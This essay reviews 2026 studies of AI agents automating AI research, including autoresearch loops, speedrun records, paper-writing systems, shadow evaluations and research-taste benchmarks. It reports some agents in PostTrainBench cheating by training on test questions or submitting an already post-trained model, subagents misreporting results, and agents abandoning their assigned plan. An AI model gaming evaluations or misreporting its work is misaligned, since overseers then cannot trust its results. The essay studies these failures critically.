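Karpathy left a private version of autoresearch running for two days on a 12-layer model from nanochat, his project for training small language models cheaply. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, so about 97 percent failed. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), each improvement still helped when combined with the others.

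Karpathy then applied the changes to a 24-layer model entered on a public leaderboard. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, contributors try to reduce the "time to GPT-2," the time a machine with eight H100 GPUs needs to train a model that beats OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 on a combination of 22 tests. The agent's changes cut this time from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or about 11 percent.

That gain is unlikely to be luck. Karpathy trained the new version five times, and its average test score was 0.269, well above the target of 0.2565. He had trained the previous record holder seven times, with scores from 0.251 to 0.268, and three of those runs missed the target. The changes also worked in a model with twice as many layers, which is encouraging because results from a small network can be a poor guide to what helps a larger one, as they were for residual connections. But the larger model, with 24 layers,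 is still tiny by the standards of the large laboratories.

The 11 percent improvement was smaller than the previous one on the leaderboard. Six days earlier, the time had fallen 27 percent, from about 2.76 to 2.02 hours, mainly because Karpathy switched to a different collection of training text. He had tried other collections many times without success before a contributor discovered this one. An agent running the public version of autoresearch could not have made the switch, because it is not allowed to change the file that prepares the data. Patel and Han found that better data did more than better recipes, which suggests that this restriction can rule out large gains.

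### Tuning and structural changes

Many of the agent's changes were tuning, or adjusting numbers such as the learning rate without altering the model's design. Mentat's *autoresearch* mentions a corrected optimizer setting from the first round, along with small changes to the architecture. Some programmers on the forum Hacker News objected that Bayesian optimization, a standard statistical method that uses past results to choose the next settings, would have found most of the improvements faster. That is plausible for tuning, but Bayesian optimization requires somebody to list the settings and their possible values first, whereas an agent can edit any line of the program.

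A forum exchange between achierius and karpathy (2026) gives clearer examples of structural changes. A second round of autoresearch had reduced the time to GPT-2 from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. Most of the agent's proposals were again tuning, but two of the successful ones required new code. One was a "smear gate," which mixes some information from the previous token into the current one. The other was a "backout" skip connection, which lets the model remove some of what its earlier layers computed before predicting.

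The agent did not invent these two parts. Karpathy had told it to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, another project that tries to train a small model as quickly as possible. The agent still had to pick suitable ideas and make them work in a different program, which is more than an automatic tuner can do. Many human researchers routinely do the same kind of work, and known methods seem to be enough for it.

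The five-minute limit also favours tuning. The New Guard describes a hobbyist's attempt with autoresearch in which adjusting the learning rate and the model's width worked best. Every structural change that added computation did worse because the model completed fewer training steps. Some of those changes might have done better in a longer run.

### Two years of records by people

Karpathy's two rounds show what agents can find, but not how much of people's progress comes from similar steps. METR (2026) studied this using the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss on eight H100 GPUs. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a speedup of about 31 times. A METR researcher, with help from an AI agent, classified each record by how difficult the idea was.

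Shallow ideas, such as upgrading a software library, and moderate ones, which took some expertise to adapt, together made training about 21 times faster. Because speed-ups multiply, deep ideas and breakthroughs account for the remaining factor of about 1.5. On the logarithmic scale used earlier for the transformer, the shallow and moderate ideas deserve 89 percent of the credit:

log 21 / log 31 ≈ 0.89.

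METR also sorted the records by where the ideas came from. Ideas imported from papers or libraries gave a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work 3.0, and ideas invented for the contest 1.6.

This is some of the best evidence for claim B, since people did nearly all of the work and most of the speedup came from applying existing knowledge. But the classification relies on one researcher's judgment, and the value of a deep idea may not show up in small models. The third record introduced Muon, a new optimizer that developers later used in much larger models such as Kimi K2. Its effect on a contest lasting a few minutes is a poor measure of its value in those models. The records also leave out failed attempts, which may have taken most of the contributors' time.

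Contributors relied less on imported ideas as the contest went on. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. The contest began well behind published research, so contributors could make rapid progress by catching up. A loop that starts from an outdated program would have the same advantage, and its early gains would poorly predict its performance at the frontier.

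Four of the later records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR judged all four to be shallow or moderate, with imported or adapted ideas. This is weak evidence of a limit on agents, because if a third of all later records were inventions, four records chosen at random would include no inventions about one time in five. One of the four agents also noticed that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. In June 2026, *Excited to share these preliminary results on our internal autoresearch system* (CLS, 2026) claimed that an automated system at Recursive had achieved the best results on both nanochat and the speedrun, but this is the company's own account.

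### Whether new directions help

In *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared six models on Karpathy's task. Each model started from the same program, which scored 0.993 bits per byte, and ran 100 experiments. The researchers then measured how useful and how novel the models' ideas were.

| Measure | Share of experiments that count | Range across models | Correlation with final gain |
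|---|---|---|---|
| Valueness | The loop kept the edit | 22–28% | −0.63 |
| Exact-match novelty | The model had not yet set the same variables to the same values in this run | 84–96% | 0.27 |
| Variable-level novelty | The model had not yet changed this variable or combination of variables in this run | 22–48% | 0.79 |
| Historical novelty | The model's written reasoning did not base the edit on a specific outside source, or the edit went beyond that source | 85–94% (four models) | −0.59 |

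Suppose a model sets the learning rate to 0.02, then to 0.03, and then changes the network's width. The second edit is new by the exact-match measure but not by the variable-level measure, and the third is new by both.

Edits that touched a new set of variables made up 37.0 percent of the experiments but produced 62.8 percent of the total improvement. Models that made more of these edits tended to finish with better scores (correlation 0.788). Zhao and colleagues suggest that effective automated research may depend on exploring new directions.

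The result is only suggestive, partly because there were just six models. If there were no real relationship, a correlation at least this strong would appear about 6 percent of the time (p = 0.063). The usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.98, so the data are compatible with almost no relationship or a nearly perfect one. The researchers also tested four measures. If none was related to the outcome and the tests were independent, at least one would show a correlation this strong about 23 percent of the time.

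New variables may also bring large gains simply because the first change to a variable often captures most of the available improvement. For example, if the best learning rate is 0.04 and the program starts at 0.01, a first edit to 0.03 brings most of the benefit and a second edit to 0.04 adds a little more. Only the first counts as exploring a new variable, although neither took any imagination. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether making a model explore more widely would improve its results.

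The measure of historical novelty is the weakest of the four. The philosopher Margaret Boden used the term for ideas that are new in all of human history. In this study, a model that halves the learning rate without citing a source gets credit for a historically novel idea, even though thousands of people have done the same. A score of 90 percent therefore mainly reflects how seldom models name their sources. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 have no score because their developers do not release the raw reasoning.

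The loop kept between 22 and 28 percent of the edits in this study, compared with about 3 percent in Karpathy's first run. Karpathy's model was already well tuned, and his run was seven times as long, so the easy improvements had probably run out. He may also have counted only the edits that survived further checks.

### Where hill climbing stalls

Hill climbing works well when improvements are independent of one another, because an agent can find them one at a time. It fails at a local optimum, where every small change makes the score worse although a better solution exists further away. An invented example with two settings shows how this happens, with scores in bits per byte (lower is better).

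| | Learning rate 0.01 | Learning rate 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Old optimizer | 1.000 | 1.015 |
| New optimizer | 1.010 | 0.960 |

The program starts with the old optimizer and the lower learning rate. Raising the learning rate or switching the optimizer alone makes the score worse, so the loop reverts either edit. An agent that makes one change at a time will therefore never reach 0.960. Residual connections came close to this pattern. They barely helped the 18-layer network, and adding layers without them increased the error, but the two changes together clearly reduced it.

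An agent can escape a local optimum by trying changes in combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With 20 changes that are either on or off, an agent can test each one alone in under two hours at 12 runs an hour. Testing all 190 pairs takes about 16 hours, and testing every possible combination takes about ten years. Knowledge can shorten this search. A model that has read that new optimizers usually need a different learning rate can change both in one edit and escape the local optimum in the table. This takes no fluid intelligence, because the method is in the textbooks. Local optima become a serious obstacle when nobody has written down which changes need to be made together.

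Agents do get stuck in practice. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (Bhushan, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B on ten machine-learning contests from the website Kaggle. It measured novelty by comparing each solution with the 877 to 3,747 public solutions to the same contest, which is much more informative than checking whether a model cites a source. On a scale from 0 to 4, GPT-5's solutions averaged 1.42 for novelty, compared with 0.74 for those of human gold medallists. But only about 21 percent of GPT-5's runs would have earned any medal.

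In one run, GPT-5 had to identify diseases from photographs of cassava leaves. By its fourth attempt, it had found an approach quite unlike anything people had tried. It kept refining this approach, but its accuracy stayed the same for six attempts in a row. The agent had no way of telling that the approach had reached its limit. A person might have gone back to an earlier idea, although the human competitors Bhushan and colleagues studied also explored less over time.

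Across all runs, changes in novelty were almost unrelated to changes in score, which seems to conflict with the correlation Zhao and colleagues found. However, the studies measure different things, since changing a new variable is a much smaller step than adopting a new approach. Bhushan and colleagues also used older models and allowed at most ten attempts per run. Together, the two studies give little reason to think novelty by itself improves results.

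Another way to escape a local optimum is to keep several versions of a program at once. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, combines a language model with evolutionary search. The model writes variations on promising programs, an automatic test scores them, and the system keeps a varied selection. In the invented example, such a search could keep the version that scored 1.010 and later raise its learning rate. Zhao and colleagues credit AlphaEvolve with practical optimizations and new algorithms. If they are right, loops guided by a score can sometimes do more than tuning.

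But keeping more versions does not always help. Bhushan and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to compare three search methods, including an evolutionary one, on three contests. The simplest, which always builds on the best solution so far, scored highest. They suspect that the search method matters less than the rest of the harness, such as how it passes information from one attempt to the next.

### Training a model to pass a test

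Karpathy's agent started with a good training program, whereas the agents in *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) had to write the code and find the training data themselves. Their task was post-training, which turns a model that only continues text into one that follows instructions. Each agent received a small language model that had not been post-trained, a test on which to improve it, internet access, and ten hours on one H100 GPU. The full benchmark combines four models with seven tests, in subjects including mathematics, programming and health advice.

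The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2 percent, while the developers' own post-trained versions of the same models scored 51.1 percent. A later version of *PostTrainBench*, presented at ICML 2026, reports 27.9 percent for the best agent. Even that is a modest improvement, since the original models scored 18.1 percent when shown a few examples before each question. Without examples, they scored 7.5 percent, often because they put their answers in the wrong format.

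Agents did much better when a test was narrow. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89 percent on a test of calling software functions, compared with 67 percent for Google's own version. But the agent only had to raise this one score, while Google was building a general assistant. Ten hours of training on function calls may well have made the model worse at other tasks, which this test does not measure.

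The agents also stayed close to familiar methods. They all relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, training on examples of good answers. Some wrote up to ten versions of their training script, but they changed the data and settings far more often than the method. Only agents based on Claude tried reinforcement learning as a second stage, following a published recipe. Rank and colleagues think that matching the developers' versions will probably require more advanced methods, and possibly new ones.

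Some agents raised their scores by cheating. They trained on the test questions or, in one case, submitted a model that its developer had already post-trained. Opus 4.6 had the best average score but also the most violations, with 12 in 84 runs. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on test data in the function-calling test, where it also achieved its most impressive result. An AI judge checked for cheating, and runs that it flagged received the original model's score. The 89 percent result therefore presumably passed the check, though Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can miss violations.

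### What the score replaces

Autoresearch automates only some of the seven steps in the research day described at the beginning. The agent proposes the idea, writes the code and runs it. Karpathy chose the problem and designed the experiment, including the five-minute limit and the measure of success. The last two steps, interpreting the result and deciding what to do next, consist of comparing two numbers. The researcher with six ambiguous training runs could not settle her question this way, because she also had to consider whether the difference was luck and whether the data were at fault.

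The loops therefore support claim B for research in which somebody has already fixed the question and the measure of success. In such research, agents can find real improvements using methods they already know, and METR's records suggest that people working under similar limits mostly do the same. Whether claim B holds for the rest of AI research depends on how much of it people can set up this way.

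When guesses are cheap to test, an agent can also afford many bad ones. At five minutes each, 700 experiments take about 58 hours on one GPU. This would cost about $145 to $175 at the H100 rental price of $2.50 to $3 an hour given by Rank and colleagues. At that price, an agent is good value even if 97 percent of its guesses are wrong. If each experiment instead took a week on a large cluster, an agent running one at a time with the same success rate would find one or two improvements a year.

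## Research papers produced by agents

An agent that produces a whole research paper has to do much of what Karpathy did for autoresearch, and it has to decide what its results mean when they can't be judged by a single number. Such papers are therefore a harder test of claim B, that AI research is mostly routine, but they are also harder to grade.

### The AI Scientist

The best-known system for producing papers is the AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI developed with university researchers. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, March 2026) describes how it works. Several of the paper's authors work for Sakana AI.

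The user names a field, and a language model proposes research ideas, each with a rationale and a plan of experiments. The system searches a database of papers and discards ideas that are too close to published work. It then writes and runs experiments, trying several variations in parallel, repairing those that crash and building on those that look best. The experiments have four stages: getting a basic version to work, tuning the settings, running the main experiments, and removing parts one at a time to see which matter. Finally, the system writes the paper from its notes and plots, and an automated reviewer grades the paper. The process takes from several hours to more than 15 hours. People fixed the order of the stages in advance, so the system never has to decide what kind of work a project needs next.

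In 2025, with the organizers' consent, the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from an AI system, but not which ones. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it in the top 45 percent. The organizers said they would probably have accepted it, but the team withdrew it, as it had planned to do with any AI-generated paper. The other two did not meet the bar for acceptance.

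The workshop's standard for acceptance was low. It accepted 70 percent of submissions, compared with 32 percent at the main conference, and the team's own researchers thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. The accepted paper also reported a negative result, which suited a workshop about methods that unexpectedly fail.

People also selected the most promising outputs at every stage. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports that the researchers picked three ideas out of 40. Lu and colleagues reply that selection only saved money, because the system would have produced the same three papers along with others. This is true, but somebody still had to find the three, partly by checking that the code did what the idea called for. A laboratory that wanted to automate research would need an agent to do this too.

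The automated reviewer is not yet a good substitute for human reviewers. It predicted conference decisions from 2025, made after its training data ended, with a balanced accuracy of 66 percent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on accepted and rejected papers, so guessing would give 50 percent. Human reviewers at another conference also reached 66 percent when the researchers compared their decisions with those of a second committee, but they made the opposite mistakes.

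| | Rejects a paper that deserves acceptance | Accepts a paper that deserves rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 52% | 17% |
| Automated reviewer | 17% | 52% |

"Deserves" here means only that the conference, or the second committee, made that decision. A lenient reviewer is a serious problem for a system that can write papers in bulk. Suppose one in ten of its papers deserves acceptance. Out of 1,000 papers, the automated reviewer would accept 83 of the 100 good ones and 468 of the 900 bad ones, so about 15 percent of the accepted papers would be good. With the human error rates, about 24 percent would be. Lu and colleagues also found that newer models wrote better papers, but they measured quality with this same reviewer.

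### Four ideas and one paper

Trehan and Chopra give a fuller account of what goes wrong. They tried to go from an idea to a paper with little more than language models and basic tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed ideas by combining pairs of recent papers, planned the experiments and evaluated the results, while Claude Code wrote and ran the programs. They pursued four ideas generated from a collection of more than 135 papers, and three failed.

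The fourth concerned jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. The proposed detection method sent a suspicious prompt to the model several times and checked whether the answers differed in meaning, since a jailbreak might produce a refusal one time and compliance the next. The method missed 85 to 98 percent of jailbreaks. An agent then proposed turning the project into a study of why the method fails. The main reason was that well-trained models refuse in nearly identical words, so their answers look consistent. Agents4Science 2025, a new conference that required an AI system as first author, accepted the paper and 47 others from 254 submissions.

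An agent sensibly changed the research question after an experiment failed. But the researchers had chosen this idea because it looked easy to carry out, and they had to point out faulty outputs and statistically insignificant results that the agents had overlooked. They also toned down the paper's claims.

The two researchers identified six kinds of failure across the four projects:

| Failure | Example |
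|---|---|
| Returning to defaults from the training data | For a project on the card game Hanabi, the agent kept going back to a software library that nobody maintains any more, despite instructions to use another |
| Drifting from the plan | When training had completed less than 1 percent of its steps in an hour, the agent replaced the planning method that the project was about with a standard one |
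| Losing track of earlier work | The agent wrote up recent results without rereading the original idea, and the draft read like a list of experiments with no motivation |
| Declaring success too early | Drafts described the work as "the first ever paper" in its field, whatever the results |
| Too little knowledge of the field | The agent went on to test a new method although its copy of the existing one performed 95 percent below published results |
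| Weak scientific taste | The agent compared two planning methods using one random starting point, in a game so easy that both almost never failed |

Few of these failures involve an unfamiliar problem. Any course on experimental method explains why one run is not enough, and researchers routinely check that the existing method works before trying to beat it. The planning project is a partial exception, because few people had tried to combine its two components, and an expert the researchers consulted had warned that it would be difficult. The agents mostly failed to apply known methods, so the trial is poor evidence that research needs fluid intelligence. It also used models from 2025, and by the following summer agents had overcome most of the engineering problems on this list.

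### Shadow evaluations

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) sought a better test than anonymous peer review, which is noisy even for human papers. When the NeurIPS conference sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the acceptances. In 2025, the company Intology reported that its system Zochi had a paper in the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language research. The main proceedings are much harder to get into than a workshop, but people had helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers, and one acceptance does not show how often the system succeeds.

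They call their alternative a shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors then review the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent did not see the findings in its training data and cannot look them up, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

They ran the test on two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first was about whether researchers can describe a language model's personality as a position in a space of traits, and control it by changing the model's parameters. The second was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. It can become less accurate without anyone noticing, for instance if a hospital's patients change and the correct diagnoses arrive only months later. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops but ignores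 harmless changes in the data.

For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credits, additional GPU credits, and internet access. It ran in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness, and could delegate work to other agents and ask several AI reviewers for comments. The researchers fixed a software bug, extended the original five-day deadline by a day, and asked for a more readable draft, but gave no hints about either question.

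| | Personality traits | TabPFN alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |

David Africa, who reviewed the first paper, objected that the agent had picked its five traits by hand. It had also trained the model on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait by counting typical words, which is close to circular. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second, wrote that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded from this that no signal inside the model could work.

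Both reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own answer to the question, and were coauthors of the study. Africa remarked in an aside that the agent had missed the point of his team's paper, which suggests that he was thinking of his own approach. But his main objections do not depend on that approach. An AI reviewer that saw only the agent's paper also criticized the hand-picked traits, and it never recommended acceptance. Both papers exceeded the page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without a review.

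A more serious limitation is that there were only two papers. If agents could write an acceptable paper half the time, both papers would still be rejected one time in four. Two failures are compatible, at the usual 95 percent level, with any success rate up to about 78 percent. Neither paper scored close to acceptance, however, which makes a high success rate less likely than this calculation suggests. There was also no human comparison. Most researchers would struggle to produce a NeurIPS paper in six days, and the original work took months. The agents' work during those six days is therefore more informative than the verdicts.

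### How the agents spent six days

The agents spent very little of the time exploring. Earlier trial runs had shown that agents settle on an approach too soon, so the researchers told them to explore for a minimum period before writing. The first agent planned about 42 hours of exploration covering three methods. After five hours, it had some basic positive results from the first method, and it ignored the other two. It also dropped its most ambitious claim, that the traits would affect behavior it had not trained, after an early test found no effect. The second agent tried six approaches to the alarm and rejected them all within 14 hours, based on small experiments with mostly artificial changes to the data.

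A small experiment is a poor reason to drop an idea. Suppose an idea has an even chance of working, and a small test would detect a working idea only 30 percent of the time and give a false positive 5 percent of the time. If the test finds nothing, the probability that the idea works is still

(0.5 × 0.70) / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 42 percent.

If a larger test would detect a working idea 90 percent of the time, the same negative result would lower the probability that the idea works to about 10 percent. The first agent used just over a third of its model credits and the second about 40 percent, so both could have run larger tests.

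But rejecting ideas quickly was not always a mistake. Nguyen wrote that, in his experience, the signals the second agent had tried do not work. The agent then made a worse error. With more than 100 hours left, it wrote a paper arguing that no alarm based on the model's internal workings could beat simpler ones, when it could have looked for a seventh approach. The study's design may have encouraged this, since the agent had to submit a paper and could not report that it had no answer.

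The agents also made little use of good advice. The AI reviewers raised many of the objections that human reviewers later raised, but listed them among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. When a reviewer challenged the basis of a paper, the agent narrowed its claims and added caveats. In about fifteen rounds of revision, neither agent abandoned its approach and started again. The first agent did try a new method near the end, in a nine-hour test on three GPUs, and reported that the method had failed.

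Kirgis and colleagues found no sign in either run that the agents had hidden or invented results. By contrast, some agents in *PostTrainBench* trained on test questions. Five times, an agent working on a subtask misreported a result, but the main agent, which the researchers had told to check such work, caught the error each time.

Some of these problems might come from the harness. A conflict between OpenClaw and Anthropic's models crashed the session 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the other, and after each crash the agent lost some of its context. The researchers doubt that the crashes mattered, because both papers had similar faults. The run with more crashes did receive the lower score, but with only two runs this could easily be chance.

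To check, they repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. Whenever the agent stopped early, the harness sent it a new review and restarted it. This agent had the opposite problem with its budget. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing the paper. It improved on the earlier run by finding a real dataset in which the data had changed over time or between groups, but it again ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. This is the researchers' own judgment, and they report no review by the original authors for this run.

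The repeat makes it unlikely that OpenClaw or Claude alone was responsible, though a better harness could still help. Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve of their coauthors whether a stronger harness might turn a failure into a moderate success. Three said yes, eight said maybe and one said no. The researchers had also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the harness after the trial runs. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, much the same mistake the research agents made.

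### Lack of creativity or failure to use feedback

The paper describes the underlying fault as a lack of creative problem solving, but the coauthors disagreed about it. Some saw a failure of reasoning, and others saw "epistemic lock-in," in which an agent commits to a view early and then cannot use feedback productively. The difference matters for claim B because an agent that cannot think of a new approach after the familiar ones fail lacks something close to fluid intelligence. If the agent could think of one but never stops to try, a change in its training or harness might be enough.

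Some evidence supports each view. Both reviewers found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early ones. But first ideas are also the easiest to draw from the existing literature. Africa observed that once those had failed, the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

A fairly small experiment could help settle the matter. Halfway through a run, a researcher could give a fresh copy of the same model the question and a short list of the failed approaches, without the project's long history. If the copy often proposed a promising new direction, the original agent was probably stuck. If it offered only weaker versions of the old ideas, a lack of creativity would be the better explanation. The agents could have tried something similar themselves by starting new agents with an empty memory, but they rarely used this ability to start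 over.

The researchers' own views may have influenced their interpretation. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves to runaway superintelligence, and a lack of creativity in the agents fits that view. They acknowledge this, and they recruited coauthors with different views and recorded their predictions in advance. The coauthors' median estimate was a 30 percent chance that the agents would produce an acceptable paper. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about likely failures expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. This did not happen, so at least one of the main findings contradicted what most of the group expected.

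### Which research steps are routine for agents

Writing code and running experiments, two of the seven steps in the research day described at the beginning, now look routine for agents. In the shadow evaluations, agents ran hundreds of experiments without help. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing in the TabPFN run, the agent worked out that a system directory was missing and repaired them. The agents also read the literature well enough to impress both reviewers, although their papers cited far fewer works than the originals did. Proposing a first set of ideas also seems close to routine.

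The agents did much worse at designing a convincing experiment, interpreting a negative result and deciding what to do next. Much of the failure involved methods that textbooks teach, such as how to choose the size of an experiment, but a researcher whose first six approaches have failed cannot look up a seventh. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much progress at leading laboratories depends on this kind of open-ended research.

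They planned to repeat their test on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. Meanwhile, Kim and colleagues have run a related but larger test, described in *Into the Unknown* (2026). Nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent papers in the computational and physical sciences. An author of the original paper supplied the direction and the grading criteria, so a poor choice of question could not explain a weak result. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of the same papers, reports that none of the 135 submissions met all the criteria. Only 21 passed the first stage, which includes checks that the numbers in a paper match the recorded results and that the code does what the paper describes.

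This result makes agents look much less accurate than the two shadow evaluations did. However, a paper fails a stage if it misses a single criterion, and many human papers might fail too. The grader was GPT-6 Astra rather than a scientist, and most of the research was not about AI. The result still suggests that giving agents a good direction is not enough.

These trials tested the choice of research question least, because people either supplied the question or selected it from the agents' proposals. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents chose their own questions and wrote five papers, which two AI models reviewed. One model rated the papers 4.4 out of 5 for correctness and 3.0 for novelty, and the other rated them 3.8 and 2.2. They placed most of the papers at or near workshop level. In 19 of the 20 reviews, they judged that a reader could partly predict the main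 answer from the experiment's design. AI reviewers are an uncertain guide to quality, but this criticism is significant because the senior researcher in Aschenbrenner's anecdote turned down an intern's experiments for the same reason.

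## Choosing ideas and experiments: tests of research taste

The senior researcher who kept turning down an intern's experiments was using research taste, which the agents that wrote whole papers often seemed to lack. But the quality of a paper also depends on programming and writing skill, so several groups tried in 2026 to measure taste separately.

Research taste covers at least four activities: choosing a question, proposing ideas for answering it, designing experiments and interpreting the results. *TastyBench*, a 2025 project, calls the first of these strategic taste and the last two tactical taste. To test any of them, researchers need a standard of good judgment, and their choice of standard affects the results a good deal. Some use the preferences of experts, some use what other scientists later published, and some run the chosen experiments to see how well they turn out.

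### Proposing ideas

In a 2024 study involving more than 100 researchers in language technology, Chenglei Si and colleagues found that judges rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of human specialists. In a 2025 follow-up, researchers carried out ideas of both kinds before judges rated them again, and the model's advantage shrank (reviewed in *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026). An idea can look original on paper because its author has overlooked the practical reason nobody has tried it, so ratings of untested ideas are a weak guide to whether they will work.

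A laboratory that runs thousands of agents also needs their ideas to differ. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) invited the researchers behind 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate hypotheses that models had generated from puzzles in their own papers. Models that answered without reasoning first tended to converge on similar hypotheses, but the hypotheses of reasoning models were as varied as the researchers' own. The lack of variety that earlier studies found in generated ideas is therefore not inherent to language models. The 6,749 scientists who took part were a small, self-selected group, which matters more for the ratings than for the comparison of variety.

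Every model still differed from people in that it seldom proposed a null hypothesis, the hypothesis that an expected effect is absent. For example, a model might offer five mechanisms by which a new learning-rate schedule helps without suggesting that the schedule doesn't help. The researcher whose schedule won in only one of its two runs needed to consider that possibility.

Agents can also study a wide range of topics without producing novel work. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes a study in which 936 agents worked for 12 weeks in laboratories run by people. People chose broad themes, such as post-training or the inner workings of language models, and the agents chose their own hypotheses and experiments. The agents covered about as many topics as recent human preprints. In a blind comparison, the agents' papers scored higher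 for rigour and clarity, but the human preprints scored higher for novelty and significance. Only 20 percent of the agents' studies introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 89 percent of the human ones.

Without human direction, the agents concentrated on small open models and slight variations on existing benchmarks. That looks like poor taste, though small models are also what anyone with little computing power can run. The study is an early preprint, and some of its ratings came from language models, so the gap between 20 and 89 percent is less certain than it looks. The gap is still large, and it concerns the part of the work that people had left to the agents.

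### Taste as a saving of computing power

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had models choose experiments and then ran the experiments, instead of asking for opinions about them. They wrote eight AI research tasks in areas such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each task has a numerical score, and they keep the tasks secret so that developers can't train on them.

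The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs all the experimental code and reports back. The model then designs its next experiment. Every model tested uses the same coding agent, so being a better programmer brings little advantage. An attempt ends when it has used one H100 GPU for 40 hours, or after 120 hours in total.

For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They paid the experts to study the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours, then had them direct the same coding agent under the same limits, without AI help in choosing or interpreting experiments. The best expert attempt on each task became the standard.

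Jaffe and Sherburn express taste as a compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = GPU-hours the expert needs / GPU-hours the model needs, for the same score.

If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a score and the model takes 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Its better choice of experiments saves as much time as doubling the GPU's speed would. Adding a second GPU would not be equivalent, because the researcher could run two experiments at once but could not use the results of one to design the other.

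Two attempts rarely finish with the same score, so the comparison uses the weaker one's final score. The weaker attempt counts as taking its full 40 hours, and the stronger one counts as taking only the hours it needed to reach that score. OpenAI's o1, for instance, has a multiplier of 0.07, meaning an expert needed about three hours to match what o1 achieved in 40.

| | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score relative to the expert |
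|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Best expert attempt | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 did better than the experts by a margin that is unlikely to be luck, but the results for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra don't rule out that they are somewhat worse than the experts. The intervals are wide because a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude between tasks, and eight tasks are too few to average this out. The expert standard is demanding because it takes the best of about three human attempts per task, whereas a model's figure averages six attempts. Opus 5.5 cost $282 per attempt, about one-thirtieth as much as an expert.

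The division of labour does not seem to have distorted the results. When Opus 4.8 wrote and ran its own code, its multiplier was 0.80, close to the 0.84 it achieved with the coding agent.

### Two growth rates from the same runs

According to Jaffe and Sherburn, the compute multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since (95 percent interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). But the final scores in the same runs, on a scale where 0 is a weak starting solution and 1 is the expert's final score, have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no statistically significant acceleration.

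The likely reason is that research on a fixed task has diminishing returns. Suppose an expert scores 0.8 after 10 hours, 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40, and three successive models reach 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 respectively after 40 hours each.

| Model's final score | Hours the expert needs to match it | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 10 / 40 = 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 20 / 40 = 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 40 | 40 / 40 = 1 |

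From the first model to the third, the final score rises by a quarter and the compute multiplier quadruples. Near the expert's level, small gains in the score correspond to many hours of computing.

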